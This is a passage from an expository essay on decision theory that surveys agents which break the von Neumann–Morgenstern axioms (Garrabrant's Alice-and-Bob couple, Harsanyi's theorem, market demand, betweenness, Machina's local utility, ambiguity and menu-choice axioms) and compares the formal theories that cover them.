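Both steps matter. Suppose the agent had a single function U and took the geometric average over outcomes instead, so that an even chance of 2 or 8 scored 4. Its score for a lottery would be the product of the terms U(x)^L(x). The logarithm of that product is

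Σ L(x)·ln U(x),

which is expected utility with ln U as the utility function. Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking, so this agent satisfies all four axioms as long as U is always positive. The agent that maximises the growth of its wealth turned out to be an expected utility maximiser for the same reason.

Taking the logarithm of Garrabrant's formula gives

Σ wᵢ·ln(Σ L(x)·Uᵢ(x)).

The logarithm now applies to each member's expected utility, after averaging over outcomes. For the two people with opposite interests, the group's score is ½ ln p + ½ ln(1 − p), which rises until p reaches one half and then falls. An expected utility maximiser's score is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one of the ends unless the line is flat.

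### Alice, Bob and the job in California

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these are the only options they will move to Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of being offered a job in California, which would suit him far better than either city and would suit Alice about as well as Boston. They will accept the offer if it comes, and otherwise they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob has already had a good chance of getting what he wants.

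Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his story if the couple gives each person equal weight. The last column leaves out the square root, which doesn't affect the ranking.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.3696 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.3600 |

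The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but reverses that preference when both come with the same 80% chance of a job in California. With no chance of the job, Bob would lose more than half of his expected utility by moving to Atlanta instead of Boston. With an 80% chance, he would lose only a fifteenth by planning on Atlanta, while Alice would gain a tenth. If the couple has to pick one city as its fallback, it switches from Boston to Atlanta when the chance of California passes 50%.

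Suppose the offer doesn't come, and a seller proposes to change their move from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. A couple that decided afresh would pay, leaving both worse off than if they had planned on Boston from the start. Garrabrant's couple is updateless, so it refuses, even if it never discussed the two cities beforehand.

Alice and Bob could also move to Boston and have Bob compensate Alice. If he can transfer utility to her one for one, they do best by choosing the plan with the highest total utility and splitting it evenly. They then choose Boston with or without the chance of California, since its total is 0.9 and Atlanta's is 0.8. Garrabrant accepts this, and says he chose such a large decision because compensation would be difficult. The example therefore works only if the members can't easily share the benefit or compensate each other for it.

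Deciding where to put zero on each person's scale is harder. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten doesn't change the couple's ranking, but adding 1 to each of them does. Atlanta then scores 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 and Boston scores 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60, so the couple prefers Atlanta even without California. The zero point is arbitrary in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so the couple needs another way to choose it. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, which also maximises a product, zero is what each person would get if the negotiations failed. That is fairly clear for two people, but in a larger group it depends on which members would keep cooperating without the others.

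### A plan that the couple itself ranks lower

The couple's preference for planning on Atlanta violates dominance, a weaker requirement than independence. Planning on Boston leads to the same result if the offer comes, and to a city the couple ranks higher if it doesn't. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² also violates independence, but it never chooses a dominated plan.

Bradley and Stefánsson describe a similar case with three people. A donor can give something to the first person, or toss a coin to decide which of the other two gets something slightly less valuable. However the coin lands, an impartial donor would prefer the result of giving to the first person. A donor who cares about spreading the chances may still choose the toss.

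Whether the couple is making a mistake depends on whose ranking counts. Alice expects to be better off with the Atlanta plan and Bob with the Boston plan, so neither plan is better for both. In general, a group that chooses this way never passes up a plan that would give every member a higher expected utility, because that plan would have a higher product. But if the couple is an agent in its own right, with its own preferences between the cities, it has chosen something worse by those preferences in one case and no better in the other.

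Bradley and Stefánsson defend the donor by treating a fair chance as a benefit in itself, even for someone who goes on to lose. Abandoning the result of the toss would take that benefit away. This defence works for the toss but is less convincing for Alice and Bob, because Bob's 80% chance of California came from an employer, and moving to Boston after he fails to get the job wouldn't take that chance away. Their reason for moving to Atlanta is that they agreed to do so when Alice accepted the California plan.

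### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument Diamond attacked comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. John Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- Each member's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- The group respects unanimity. If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

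It follows that the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Suppose Alice would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. Compare two lotteries:

- A coin decides whether both get their favourite or both get a coconut.
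- A coin decides which of them gets their favourite, and the other gets a coconut.

Each person has the same chances in both lotteries, so by unanimity the group is indifferent between them. Let W be the group's utility, with W = 0 when both get a coconut. Since the group satisfies the VNM axioms, it values each lottery at the average of its outcomes:

½·W(apple, strawberry) + ½·0 = ½·W(apple, coconut) + ½·W(coconut, strawberry).

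Multiplying by two shows that the value of pleasing both people is the sum of the values of pleasing each one alone. When only Alice's fruit varies, the group must rank lotteries as she does, so its utility rises in proportion to hers. The same is true for Bob. The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of theirs.

Garrabrant accepts the first and third premises and rejects the second, because his group violates independence. (The third premise holds in full only when everyone's expected utility is positive. If anyone's is zero, the product stays zero however much the others gain.) The product rule ranks the two fruit lotteries equally, as unanimity requires, but it doesn't value them at the average of their outcomes. If a favourite fruit has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0, pleasing only one person scores 0 whoever it is, while tossing a coin to choose that person scores ¼, because each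 person's expected utility is then ½.

For a group that maximises a weighted sum, the chance of California doesn't affect the choice between Atlanta and Boston. Alice gains 0.2 from Atlanta and Bob loses 0.3, so the group prefers Atlanta exactly when Alice's weight is more than 1.5 times Bob's. The product rule in effect changes the weights. A small gain for one person raises the product in proportion to the gain divided by that person's expected utility, so whoever expects less counts for more. Without the job, Alice expects 0.4 and Bob 0.5, so her weight is 1.25 times his. With the job, Alice expects 0.44 and Bob 0.84, so her weight is about 1.9 times his.

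The couple therefore behaves like one of Harsanyi's groups, with suitable weights, in any one problem where it can randomise. Similarly, a graduate who plans her whole life behaves as if she had an exchange rate between love and money. The couple's weights aren't fixed, but we can see this only by comparing several problems.

The other way to avoid Harsanyi's conclusion is to give up unanimity when there is risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite philosophers who respect unanimous preferences between certain outcomes but not always between lotteries. Suppose a group of two favours equal results by maximising the expected sum of the square roots of its members' utilities. The members can have 0.45 each for certain, or toss a fair coin that gives both of them 1 or both of them 0. Both prefer the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each. But the certain option scores 2 × √0.45 ≈ 1.34 and the toss scores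 1, so the group overrules them both. This group satisfies all the VNM axioms but sometimes rejects an option that every member prefers.

Harsanyi saw no reason why the axioms should bind individuals but not societies. In 1953 he had also given another argument, which Mongin and Pivato (2018) call the Impartial Observer Theorem in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*. In this argument, an observer has an equal chance of being any member of society. If the observer satisfies the VNM axioms and agrees with each member about what would be best in that member's place, the observer's utility is the average of everyone's utility. Garrabrant uses the same thought experiment to justify the product, but takes a geometric average over the people the observer might be, which makes the observer more cautious about ending up as someone badly off. Mongin and Pivato report a related difficulty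 with the original theorem, that it gives the observer a particular attitude to risk when other observers might have different ones.

### Merging with a coin toss

Wei Dai applied the problem to AI systems that want to merge. Suppose one system cares only about turning at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, and another wants the same for staples. If they build a successor that maximises the expected sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The system with the less likely goal will therefore refuse to merge. Both might agree to a successor that gave each goal about an even chance, but one that maximised the expected sum wouldn't do that.

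They could instead toss a coin before the merger and build an expected utility maximiser with the winner's goal. The successor then satisfies all four axioms. Any group that can bind itself in advance and foresees what it will face can do the same. The founders as a group are still not an expected utility maximiser, since they strictly prefer tossing the coin to building either successor directly. But a group can satisfy its wish for fairness once, at the beginning, without continuing to violate independence afterwards.

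### Making the job offer part of the outcome

One critic of Garrabrant's example thinks the couple doesn't violate independence, because its utility function should depend on both the city and whether Bob got the offer. On this view, "Atlanta after the offer fell through" can have a higher utility than "Boston after the offer fell through", and agents still care about facts in the world without their preferences depending on probabilities.

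This kind of redescription works for an 80% chance of an offer, but it fails when the odds change. Suppose the chance had been only 10% and the offer again fell through. The facts would be the same, so an expected utility maximiser with the critic's utility function would again choose Atlanta. The couple would choose Boston, because 10% is too small a chance for Bob to have had his share. With the utilities in the table, the plan with Boston scores 0.22 and the plan with Atlanta about 0.16.

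To fit both cases, the outcomes would have to include how likely the offer had been. Bradley and Stefánsson consider something like this for Diamond's example, and treat the choice between adding chances to the outcomes and giving up the axiom as partly a choice of model. But adding chances creates impossible lotteries, as adding the method of allocation did for the mother with one treat. A commenter on Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* accepts that we could describe the couple as also caring about a fair process, but finds it more natural to say that they violate independence. They clearly do violate it if the outcomes are just the places where Alice and Bob might live.

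### A market whose aims depend on what might have happened

Salamon asks whether minds tend to become expected utility maximisers as they develop, or whether they could grow into and keep any of several mathematical patterns. She thinks there may be several, and suggests economies as a "maybe-example". An economy has no fixed utility function, because people with different goals gain and lose money. Somebody who cares a lot about an event may spend money preparing for it, and then has less influence if it doesn't happen. Adding a chance of the event therefore changes the economy's preferences in the case where it doesn't occur. Salamon takes this idea from Garrabrant.

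A small market shows how the shift happens. Fay has boats and Gus has carts, and each has £70 to spend on repairs at the only workshop in town. On a dry day, the workshop's time is worth the same to both. In a flood, it is worth three times as much to Fay but the same to Gus. The workshop sells its time in advance, at separate prices for a dry day and a flood.

If there is no chance of a flood, the workshop's time on a dry day costs £140, and Fay and Gus each buy half. If the chance of a flood is 20%, the market clears at £60 for time in a flood and £80 for time on a dry day. Fay buys all the time in a flood and spends her last £10 on an eighth of the time on a dry day, and Gus buys the other seven eighths. If the day then turns out dry, the workshop spends an eighth of its time on boats, instead of the half it would have spent if there had been no chance of a flood.

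The flood plays the same part here as California did for the couple, and the resemblance is exact in this case because the market's division of the workshop's time maximises the product of Fay's and Gus's expected utilities. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved a result of this kind for betting pools in 1959. It holds when each trader has a fixed amount to spend and gets utility in proportion to what they buy. Each trader's utility is raised to the power of their share of the money before the utilities are multiplied. Markets in general needn't maximise any such product.

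The market also keeps to its plan more easily than the couple does. On a dry day, Fay might wish she had half of the workshop's time, but Gus owns most of it and has no reason to give it back, so a seller can't profit by offering to undo the trade. Nobody has to turn down something they prefer for the sake of an earlier plan, since the contracts already record what each of them gave up.

Real markets do this imperfectly. Economists have known since Gérard Debreu's work in the 1950s that theorems about trade under certainty also cover risky trade if we count an umbrella in the rain and an umbrella in the sun as different goods. But as Mongin and Pivato point out, each of these goods then needs its own market, and most of those markets don't exist. Without them, Fay can't buy workshop time that she gets only if there is a flood. She might have to build a spare boat or keep cash in hand instead,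 and how much influence she loses on a dry day depends on what she could buy.

Salamon calls economies a maybe-example because she knows of no mathematics that shows how or why an economy would protect itself against invading armies, thieves, or people who want to capture its central bank. Some city-states defended themselves, but that isn't a general theory. She adds that there is no such mathematics for an expected utility maximiser either, since its axioms don't explain how it stops new goals from taking over parts of its mind. She therefore thinks the two examples may be equally weak on this point. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the VNM agent as the only stable possibility, but it doesn't show that either example is stable.

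### How varied total demand can be

Economists have a precise theorem about how a market's total behaviour can vary, which Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu proved between 1972 and 1974. For any list of prices p, let z(p) be the market's excess demand, meaning the total amount of each good that traders want minus the total amount they own. If the traders have ordinary preferences (continuous, always wanting more, and favouring mixed bundles over extreme ones), then z has three properties as long as all prices are positive:

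- Continuity: a small change in prices causes only a small change in excess demand.
- Homogeneity: multiplying all prices by the same number changes nothing, so it doesn't matter whether prices are in pounds or pence.
- Walras's law: p·z(p) = 0. The total value of excess demand is zero, because each trader spends exactly what their own goods are worth.

By the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, these are almost the only restrictions. For any function with the three properties, some group of traders with ordinary preferences has exactly that excess demand at all prices where no good is nearly free compared with the others. In Debreu's version, the group needs only as many traders as there are goods. We can choose both what the traders want and what they own.

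A market can therefore behave in ways that no single consistent shopper would. Suppose Fay owns 10 fish and always wants to consume four fish with every sack of grain, while Gus owns 10 sacks of grain and always wants to consume four sacks with every fish. A sack costs £1.

| | Fish cost £1 | Fish cost £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fay wants | 8 fish, 2 sacks | 8.9 fish, 2.2 sacks |
| Gus wants | 2 fish, 8 sacks | 1.7 fish, 6.7 sacks |
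| Total | 10 fish, 10 sacks | 10.6 fish, 8.9 sacks |

Total demand for fish rises when fish become more expensive, because Fay becomes richer and likes fish. We can treat these totals as the purchases of one shopper. At the lower price, the shopper has £20 and buys 10 of each good, although the bundle bought at the higher price would cost only about £19.40. At the higher price, the shopper has £30, exactly enough for 10 of each, but buys the other bundle. No utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits both choices, even though Fay and Gus each have consistent preferences.

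These markets can still be efficient. Every competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off, according to the first welfare theorem described by Mongin and Pivato. The theorem assumes that traders agree about what they are trading and are certain of it. It applies to Fay and Gus and to a market with much stranger total demand. So requiring a group to leave no gains from trade unused puts almost no restriction on how its total demand responds to prices.

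That variety comes mostly from changes in how wealth is distributed among the traders. If moving a pound from one trader to another never changed total demand, the market would act like a single shopper. The variety also depends on the observer not knowing what each trader owns. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that if an observer knows each trader's possessions as well as the prices, some observations could not come from any market of ordinary traders in equilibrium.

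The theorem is about excess demand, which is a list of quantities at given prices, whereas independence is a condition on preferences between lotteries. So the theorem doesn't show that markets can rank lotteries in almost any way. Debreu's umbrellas partly connect the two, since a bundle of goods for different kinds of weather amounts to a bet. But the traders in the theorem can have any ordinary preferences over such bundles. If they all have to be expected utility maximisers, each trader's utility for a bundle is a probability-weighted sum over the kinds of weather, and the theorem doesn't settle how much variety in excess demand would remain.

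The theorem also doesn't show that a market is an agent. A function can describe purchases without describing anything that has aims, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a single equilibrium or a stable one. In the market for fish and grain, supply equals demand only when a fish costs the same as a sack of grain. If the price of fish rises slightly above that, the traders want more fish than there are, and the shortage pushes the price up further. Salamon is looking for other patterns of mind that could last. The theorem provides an enormous variety of patterns but no reason to expect any particular one to last.

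## General axioms that cover several of these agents

Each agent described so far breaks at least one VNM axiom, and most follow some weaker condition in its place:

| Agent | What it breaks | What it keeps or adds | How it compares two options | What it needs over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival first | Continuity | The other three axioms | By the first utility function on which their averages differ | Nothing extra |
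| Cyclic preferences | Transitivity, independence | Convexity, symmetry | By whether φ(p, q) is positive | A plan it follows against later preferences |
| Graduate with gaps | Completeness, usual continuity | Independence, continuity for sequences | By whether every utility function in a set agrees | Memory of what it turned down |
| Risk-weighted investor | Independence | Independence among gambles that order the states alike | By utility, with r applied to the chance of doing at least as well | A plan it sticks to, or a count of past risks |
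| Worst-case bettor | Independence, when odds are unknown | Certainty-independence, uncertainty aversion | By lowest expected utility over a set of priors | A plan it sticks to, or limits on its priors |
| Alice and Bob | Independence | Unanimity between members | By the product of their expected utilities | A joint plan they stick to |

Four of the six agents violate the independence axiom, so one way to find a more general theory is to ask how far the axiom can be weakened before it allows almost any preferences.

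### The triangle of lotteries

Economists draw lotteries over three prizes as points in a triangle. Suppose the prizes are nothing, £1 million and £5 million. A point's distance to the right is the chance of nothing, and its height is the chance of £5 million. The remaining probability is the chance of £1 million, so the bottom left corner represents £1 million for certain.

As HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility* explains, moving up or to the left always shifts probability towards a better prize. Indifference lines, which join lotteries that an agent finds equally good, therefore slope upwards for anyone who prefers more money.

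An expected utility maximiser's indifference lines are straight and parallel. If the three prizes have utilities 0, m and 1, a lottery with probability p₁ of nothing and p₃ of £5 million has expected utility p₃ + m(1 − p₁ − p₃), so every line has slope m/(1 − m). This slope determines all the agent's choices among these lotteries. It is the number of percentage points by which the chance of £5 million must rise to make up for each percentage point added to the risk of getting nothing.

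Allais's two choices involve the same movement across the triangle. Going from the certain million to the 89/10/1 gamble moves one point right and ten points up, and so does going from an 11% chance of £1 million to a 10% chance of £5 million. An agent takes the safer option both times if its lines all have a slope above 10, and the riskier option both times if they all have a slope below 10. If the lines are straight, the person Allais described must have steep ones near the certain million and flatter ones near the corner where winning nothing is certain.

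### Straight lines that fan out

Weakening independence to betweenness produces lines of this kind. If an agent prefers P to Q, betweenness requires it to rank every mixture of the two below P and above Q. If it is indifferent between P and Q, it must find every mixture of them as good as either one.

The economist Chew Soo Hong developed theories based on this condition in the 1980s. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, combined it with completeness, transitivity, a form of continuity and a weak requirement to prefer better prizes. An agent that satisfies these axioms gives each lottery L the score v that solves

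Σ L(x)·u(x, v) = v,

where u(x, v) is 0 for the worst prize and 1 for the best. The score appears on both sides because each indifference line has its own utility function. To find that function, take one line, ignore the others, and draw new lines parallel to it. The new lines belong to an expected utility maximiser, and its utility function is the one for the original line.

For example, let u(£1m, v) = 0.85 + 0.1v. A certain million then scores v = 0.85 + 0.1v, which gives 0.944. The same calculation for the other options gives:

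| | Score |
|---|---|
| £1m for certain | 0.944 |
| 89/10/1 gamble | 0.940 |
| 11% chance of £1m | 0.0945 |
| 10% chance of £5m | 0.1000 |

The agent makes both of Allais's choices. Its indifference line through the certain million has a slope of 17, and the line through the 10% chance of £5 million has a slope of about 6. All its indifference lines would meet at a single point outside the triangle, so the agent fits weighted utility, the transitive version of Fishburn's theory. Betweenness alone allows the slopes to vary in other ways, as long as the lines never cross inside the triangle.

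Dekel gives two reasons for wanting betweenness. Players may have to randomise in equilibrium, so the standard proof that a game has an equilibrium assumes they never rank a mixture below both of its parts. Jerry Green also showed that an agent is consistent over time exactly when it never ranks a mixture above both of its parts. Betweenness satisfies both conditions. Green's sense of consistency must be weaker than Hammond's, which leads to independence.

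It excludes the mother and the couple, who prefer a coin toss to getting either result for certain. It also excludes the risk-weighted investor. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the investor scores a lottery at (1 − p₁)² + p₃², so its indifference curves are arcs of circles centred on the corner where the outcome with utility 0 is certain. A straight line between two points on an arc passes closer to the centre, where scores are lower, so the investor likes a mixture of two equally good lotteries less than either one.

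Betweenness doesn't prevent conflicts between plans and later choices. Suppose the agent in the example has an 11% chance of being offered the safe and risky investments, otherwise gets nothing, and leaves instructions with a stockbroker beforehand. It tells the broker to take the risky investment, since a 10% chance of £5 million scores higher than an 11% chance of £1 million. But once the investments are on offer, the safe one scores 0.944 and the risky one 0.909, so the agent would then choose the safe one.

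### Curves of almost any shape

Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that for any complete, transitive and suitably continuous ranking of lotteries, there is a continuous function V that gives better lotteries higher scores. Without betweenness, the indifference curves can have almost any shape, as long as they don't cross, and they slope upwards if the agent always prefers better prizes.

The triangle shows roughly how much preferences can vary under each set of axioms. Under expected utility, all indifference lines have the same slope, so only one number can vary. Under betweenness, each line can have its own slope, so the slopes are a function of one variable. If the ranking only has to be continuous, V itself can vary, and it is a function of two variables.

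Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, found a way to reason about much of this class at once. He assumed that V is smooth. A smooth curve looks straight from close enough, and in the same way a smooth V looks like expected utility when the changes are small. For any lottery Q close to P,

V(Q) − V(P) ≈ Σ [Q(x) − P(x)]·U(x; P).

The function U(x; P) is the agent's local utility function at P. It measures how fast the agent's score rises as a little probability moves to prize x.

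The investor's local utility functions show why it makes Allais's choices:

| Starting lottery | Nothing | £1m | £5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1m for certain | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% chance of £5m | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An investor who is certain to receive £1 million gains almost nothing from exchanging a tiny part of that certainty for a chance of £5 million, but loses a good deal from a tiny risk of getting nothing. When the chance of winning is only 10%, the investor values a £5 million prize twice as much as a £1 million prize.

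The approximation is accurate only for small changes. If the investor gives up a guaranteed £1 million for a 0.1% risk of nothing and a 1% chance of £5 million, the local function implies a loss of 0.002, and the true loss is 0.0019. For Allais's gamble, where both changes are ten times larger, the local function implies a loss of 0.02, about twice the true figure. Bardsley's *Local utility functions* (1993) makes the same point about large changes in risk and gives a formula for the local functions of some common decision rules.

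Even so, we can use local functions to prove facts about large changes. Suppose every local utility function rises with the amount of money. We can improve a lottery by moving probability to larger prizes in many tiny steps. Each step raises expected utility under the local function at that point, so the agent prefers the final lottery to the original. Similarly, if every local function gives each extra pound less value than the one before, the agent dislikes any change that spreads out the prizes without raising their average. Economists had used facts like these about a single utility function to prove many results about risk, and Machina's method extends some of them to agents that break independence.

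The method doesn't apply to every continuous ranking. Dekel constructed an agent that satisfies betweenness over three prizes but has no smooth V. He recovered the results about better prizes and risk aversion for such agents by using the utility function of each indifference line instead. When prizes can be any amount of money, formulas like the investor's also fail Machina's original smoothness condition. Economists later relaxed that condition, and Ai, at the University of Minnesota, showed that more theories count as smooth under weaker conditions.

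### Two kinds of caution with one formula

The investor is cautious about known risks, and the worst-case bettor is cautious about unknown ones. A formula called Choquet expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, connects the two. It scores an act by working up from the worst outcome, as Buchak's formula does, but weights each improvement by a number attached directly to an event:

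u(x₁) + v(E₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + v(Eₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Here Eᵢ is the event that the agent gets xᵢ or something better. An impossible event has weight 0 and a certain event has weight 1. Adding states to an event never lowers its weight, but the weights of separate events needn't add up as probabilities do. The theory requires independence only among acts that rank the states in the same order. If the agent has probabilities and sets v(E) = r(P(E)), the formula becomes Buchak's.

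The encyclopedia applies this to Ellsberg's urn with weights of 1/3 for red, 1/9 each for black and yellow, 4/9 for red-or-yellow and 2/3 for black-or-yellow. If red-or-black also has a weight of 4/9, these weights equal the scores of a worst-case bettor who thinks the probability of black lies between 1/9 and 5/9.

The match is no accident. Suppose that for any two events,

v(E) + v(F) ≤ v(E and F) + v(E or F).

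The agent then behaves as if it judged acts by their worst case over all distributions that give every event at least its weight. The investor with r(p) = p² meets this condition. It values a bet that pays £100 if a coin lands heads at £25, as would a worst-case bettor who thought heads could have any probability from one quarter to three quarters. The two make the same choices, although only the investor is sure that the coin is fair.

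The formula doesn't cover every worst-case bettor, because some sets of distributions can't be described by minimum probabilities for events alone.

### Rational preferences under ambiguity

Cerreia-Vioglio, Ghirardato and colleagues (2011), in *Rational preferences under ambiguity*, cover all worst-case bettors and many other agents that face unknown odds. They use four axioms:

- The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and it isn't indifferent between everything.
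- An act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good in every state.
- Independence holds for lotteries with known probabilities.
- If f is better than g and g better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.

They call any preferences that satisfy the first two axioms rational. The four together hold exactly when the agent finds f at least as good as g if and only if

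I(u(f)) ≥ I(u(g)),

where u(f) lists the utility of f in each state, and I is a continuous function that turns such a list into a score. The score never falls when the utility in some state rises, and a sure outcome's score is its own utility.

This allows caution to vary with the stakes. Someone who values a bet with a $10 prize at $3 could value the same bet with a $1,000 prize above or below $300, even if every dollar is worth the same to them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms would require exactly $300.

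The axioms don't mention a set of priors, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show how to find one by looking for preferences that no mixing can reverse. In Ellsberg's urn, a worst-case bettor who allows any proportion of black to yellow prefers a bet on red to a bet on black. Mixing each bet half and half with a bet on yellow reverses this preference, because yellow hedges black. The mixture with red then has a worst-case value of 1/6, and the mixture with black has 1/3. But no mixing makes a bet on red better than a bet on red-or-black.

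Some of an agent's preferences between two acts stay the same however both acts are mixed with a third. These preferences form a second ranking, represented by a unique closed and convex set of priors. One act ranks at least as high as another in it exactly when every prior in the set gives the first act at least as high an expected utility. This ranking can leave some pairs of acts unranked, as Truman Bewley's does. The agent's score for an act lies between the act's lowest and highest expected utility over the set, but its position between these limits can change from act to act, so the formula leaves much of the agent's behaviour open.

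The set describes the agent's choices and needn't match what the agent thinks possible. Suppose an agent allows for any number of black balls, but values each bet by averaging its worst-case expected payoff with its expected payoff under a best estimate that black and yellow are equally likely. It chooses exactly like an agent that considers only the worst case and thinks black has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and the theorem yields this narrower range.

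Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, start with two rankings for the same agent. The first covers choices that are objectively rational, meaning the agent can convince others that they are right. In the model, this requires every prior to agree, so the ranking can be incomplete. The second is complete, and the agent uses it when it has to choose without such agreement. It never contradicts the first ranking, and it favours a sure outcome whenever the first doesn't support the uncertain act. The second ranking is then the worst-case rule with the same priors, so Bewley's agent and the worst-case bettor differ only in whether they have completed their preferences.

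The four axioms require a complete and transitive ranking, so they exclude the graduate and the agent with cyclic preferences. Continuity excludes the agent that puts survival first, and independence for known probabilities excludes the investor. The axioms also do not resolve the bettor's problems with new information, because all four concern a single choice.

### Keeping only independence

Kazuhiro Hara, Efe Ok and Gil Riella took the opposite approach in 2019. They kept independence and asked what follows if an agent may violate completeness, transitivity and continuity. The agent then has a collection of groups of utility functions, and finds L at least as good as M exactly when every function in at least one group gives L at least as much expected utility as M. The graduate has a single group, and an ordinary expected utility maximiser has a single group with only one function.

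The triangle helps to explain why this works. Independence implies that the agent's preference between L and M depends only on the direction of the arrow from M to L, not its position or length. For each direction the agent prefers to move in, we can group all the utility functions whose expected utility rises in that direction. No other direction raises expected utility for every function in the group, so the agent prefers L to M exactly when every function in at least one group gives L the higher expected utility. The argument works for any finite number of prizes.

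An agent of this kind can have cyclic preferences. Imagine that it takes a majority vote among three utility functions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second function | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third function | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Two of the three functions favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. Any two functions can decide the vote. Since each function satisfies independence, so does the vote, and mixing both A and B with C doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers.

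This makes the agent worse off in one respect than the cyclic agent with SSB utility, which always has an unbeaten mixture to choose. Every mixture here is beaten, because it gives some chance to A, B or C, and moving that chance to whichever option beats that one produces a lottery that the majority prefers.

The theorem does not cover the investor, the couple or the agent with SSB utility, because they violate independence. It also shows that independence alone requires little, since it allows any set of approved directions.

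### Choosing from menus

All these theorems start from comparisons between two options, which can fail to show that an option is never the best when more are available. In the weather example, the umbrella gives 6 in rain and 4 in the dry, going without gives 0 and 10, and the hat gives 2 and 6. An agent with no idea how likely rain is might accept the hat when the only alternative is the umbrella, and also when it is going without. But with all three available, the hat isn't the best choice for any probability of rain.

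A choice function specifies which options are acceptable in each menu, so it can reject the hat only when the full menu is available. In 2010, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane published axioms for choice functions that accept an option when it has the highest expected utility under at least one combination of probabilities and utilities in a set. The philosopher Isaac Levi had proposed this rule in 1974.

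Choices from menus can also distinguish agents that pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose one agent thinks the probability of rain is either 20% or 80%, and another thinks it could be anything from 20% to 80%. An option that is better than another at both 20% and 80% is also better at every probability in between, so the two agents have the same unanimous preferences. Now suppose both can choose between the umbrella, going without, and a coat that gives 5.5 whether or not it rains. The coat is best at 50%, so the second agent is allowed to choose it. The first agent isn't, because going without is best at 20% and the umbrella is best at 80%.

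Jasper De Bock and Gert de Cooman later gave more general axioms. In their account, an agent has a set of preference orders, each transitive and obeying independence but possibly incomplete, and accepts an option if at least one order ranks nothing on the menu above it. The axioms cover the graduate, the agent that puts survival first and agents that follow Levi's rule. They don't cover agents with cyclic preferences, or the investor and the worst-case bettor, whose preferences break independence.

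### A formula for every preference

None of these theorems covers both the graduate and the investor, but generalised expected utility covers every agent. Chu and Halpern (2003), in *Great Expectations. Part I*, define it by replacing probabilities with measures of plausibility, which needn't be numbers, and letting utilities be things like "good" or "terrible". They replace multiplication and addition with other operations, and "greater than" with any comparison that counts each value as at least as good as itself. They prove that every preference relation on acts can be represented as maximising generalised expected utility, even if it satisfies no condition of rationality.

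A simple construction shows how this is possible. Let an event's plausibility be the event itself, and a consequence's utility be the consequence itself. "Multiplying" them forms a pair, and "adding" lists the pairs. The generalised expected utility of taking an umbrella is then something like "dry clothes if it rains, a nuisance if it doesn't", which is just a description of the act. We can define "greater" to mean "preferred by the agent".

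Chu and Halpern expect the objection that this gives no guidance about what to choose, and call that "a feature, not a bug". They want a common language for comparing decision rules, and their framework can be useful for that. Suppose an agent has two priors for Ellsberg's urn, one with no black balls and one with no yellow balls. It gives each bet a pair of expected utilities, (1/3, 1/3) for red and (0, 2/3) for black. If a pair is "greater" when it is at least as high under both priors and higher under one, the agent can't rank the bets, as in Bewley's theory. If the pair with the higher minimum is "greater", the agent prefers red, as the worst-case bettor does. Agents using these two rules calculate the same values and differ only in how they compare them. Chu and Halpern also show which restriction on the operations corresponds to each of Savage's axioms.

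But having such a formula isn't evidence that an agent is rational, since an agent that chose at random from every pair would have one too. Dekel and Lipman (2009) explain in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* that a representation theorem is useful because it identifies the behaviour that would refute a model. A model that can be adjusted to fit anything adds no understanding if each new observation needs another adjustment. By this standard, betweenness is a much more informative generalisation of expected utility, because it is refuted if an agent even once strictly prefers a coin toss to each of its two results.

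### Classifying whole packages

An unreviewed research post from 2026 proposes classifying more than preferences. Whether the risk-weighted investor can lose money for nothing depends on whether it sticks to its plans, which its formula doesn't settle. The post therefore classifies packages that answer three questions:

- How does the agent score a gamble?
- What does it suppose would be different if it chose another act?
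- How do its earlier plans affect its later choices?

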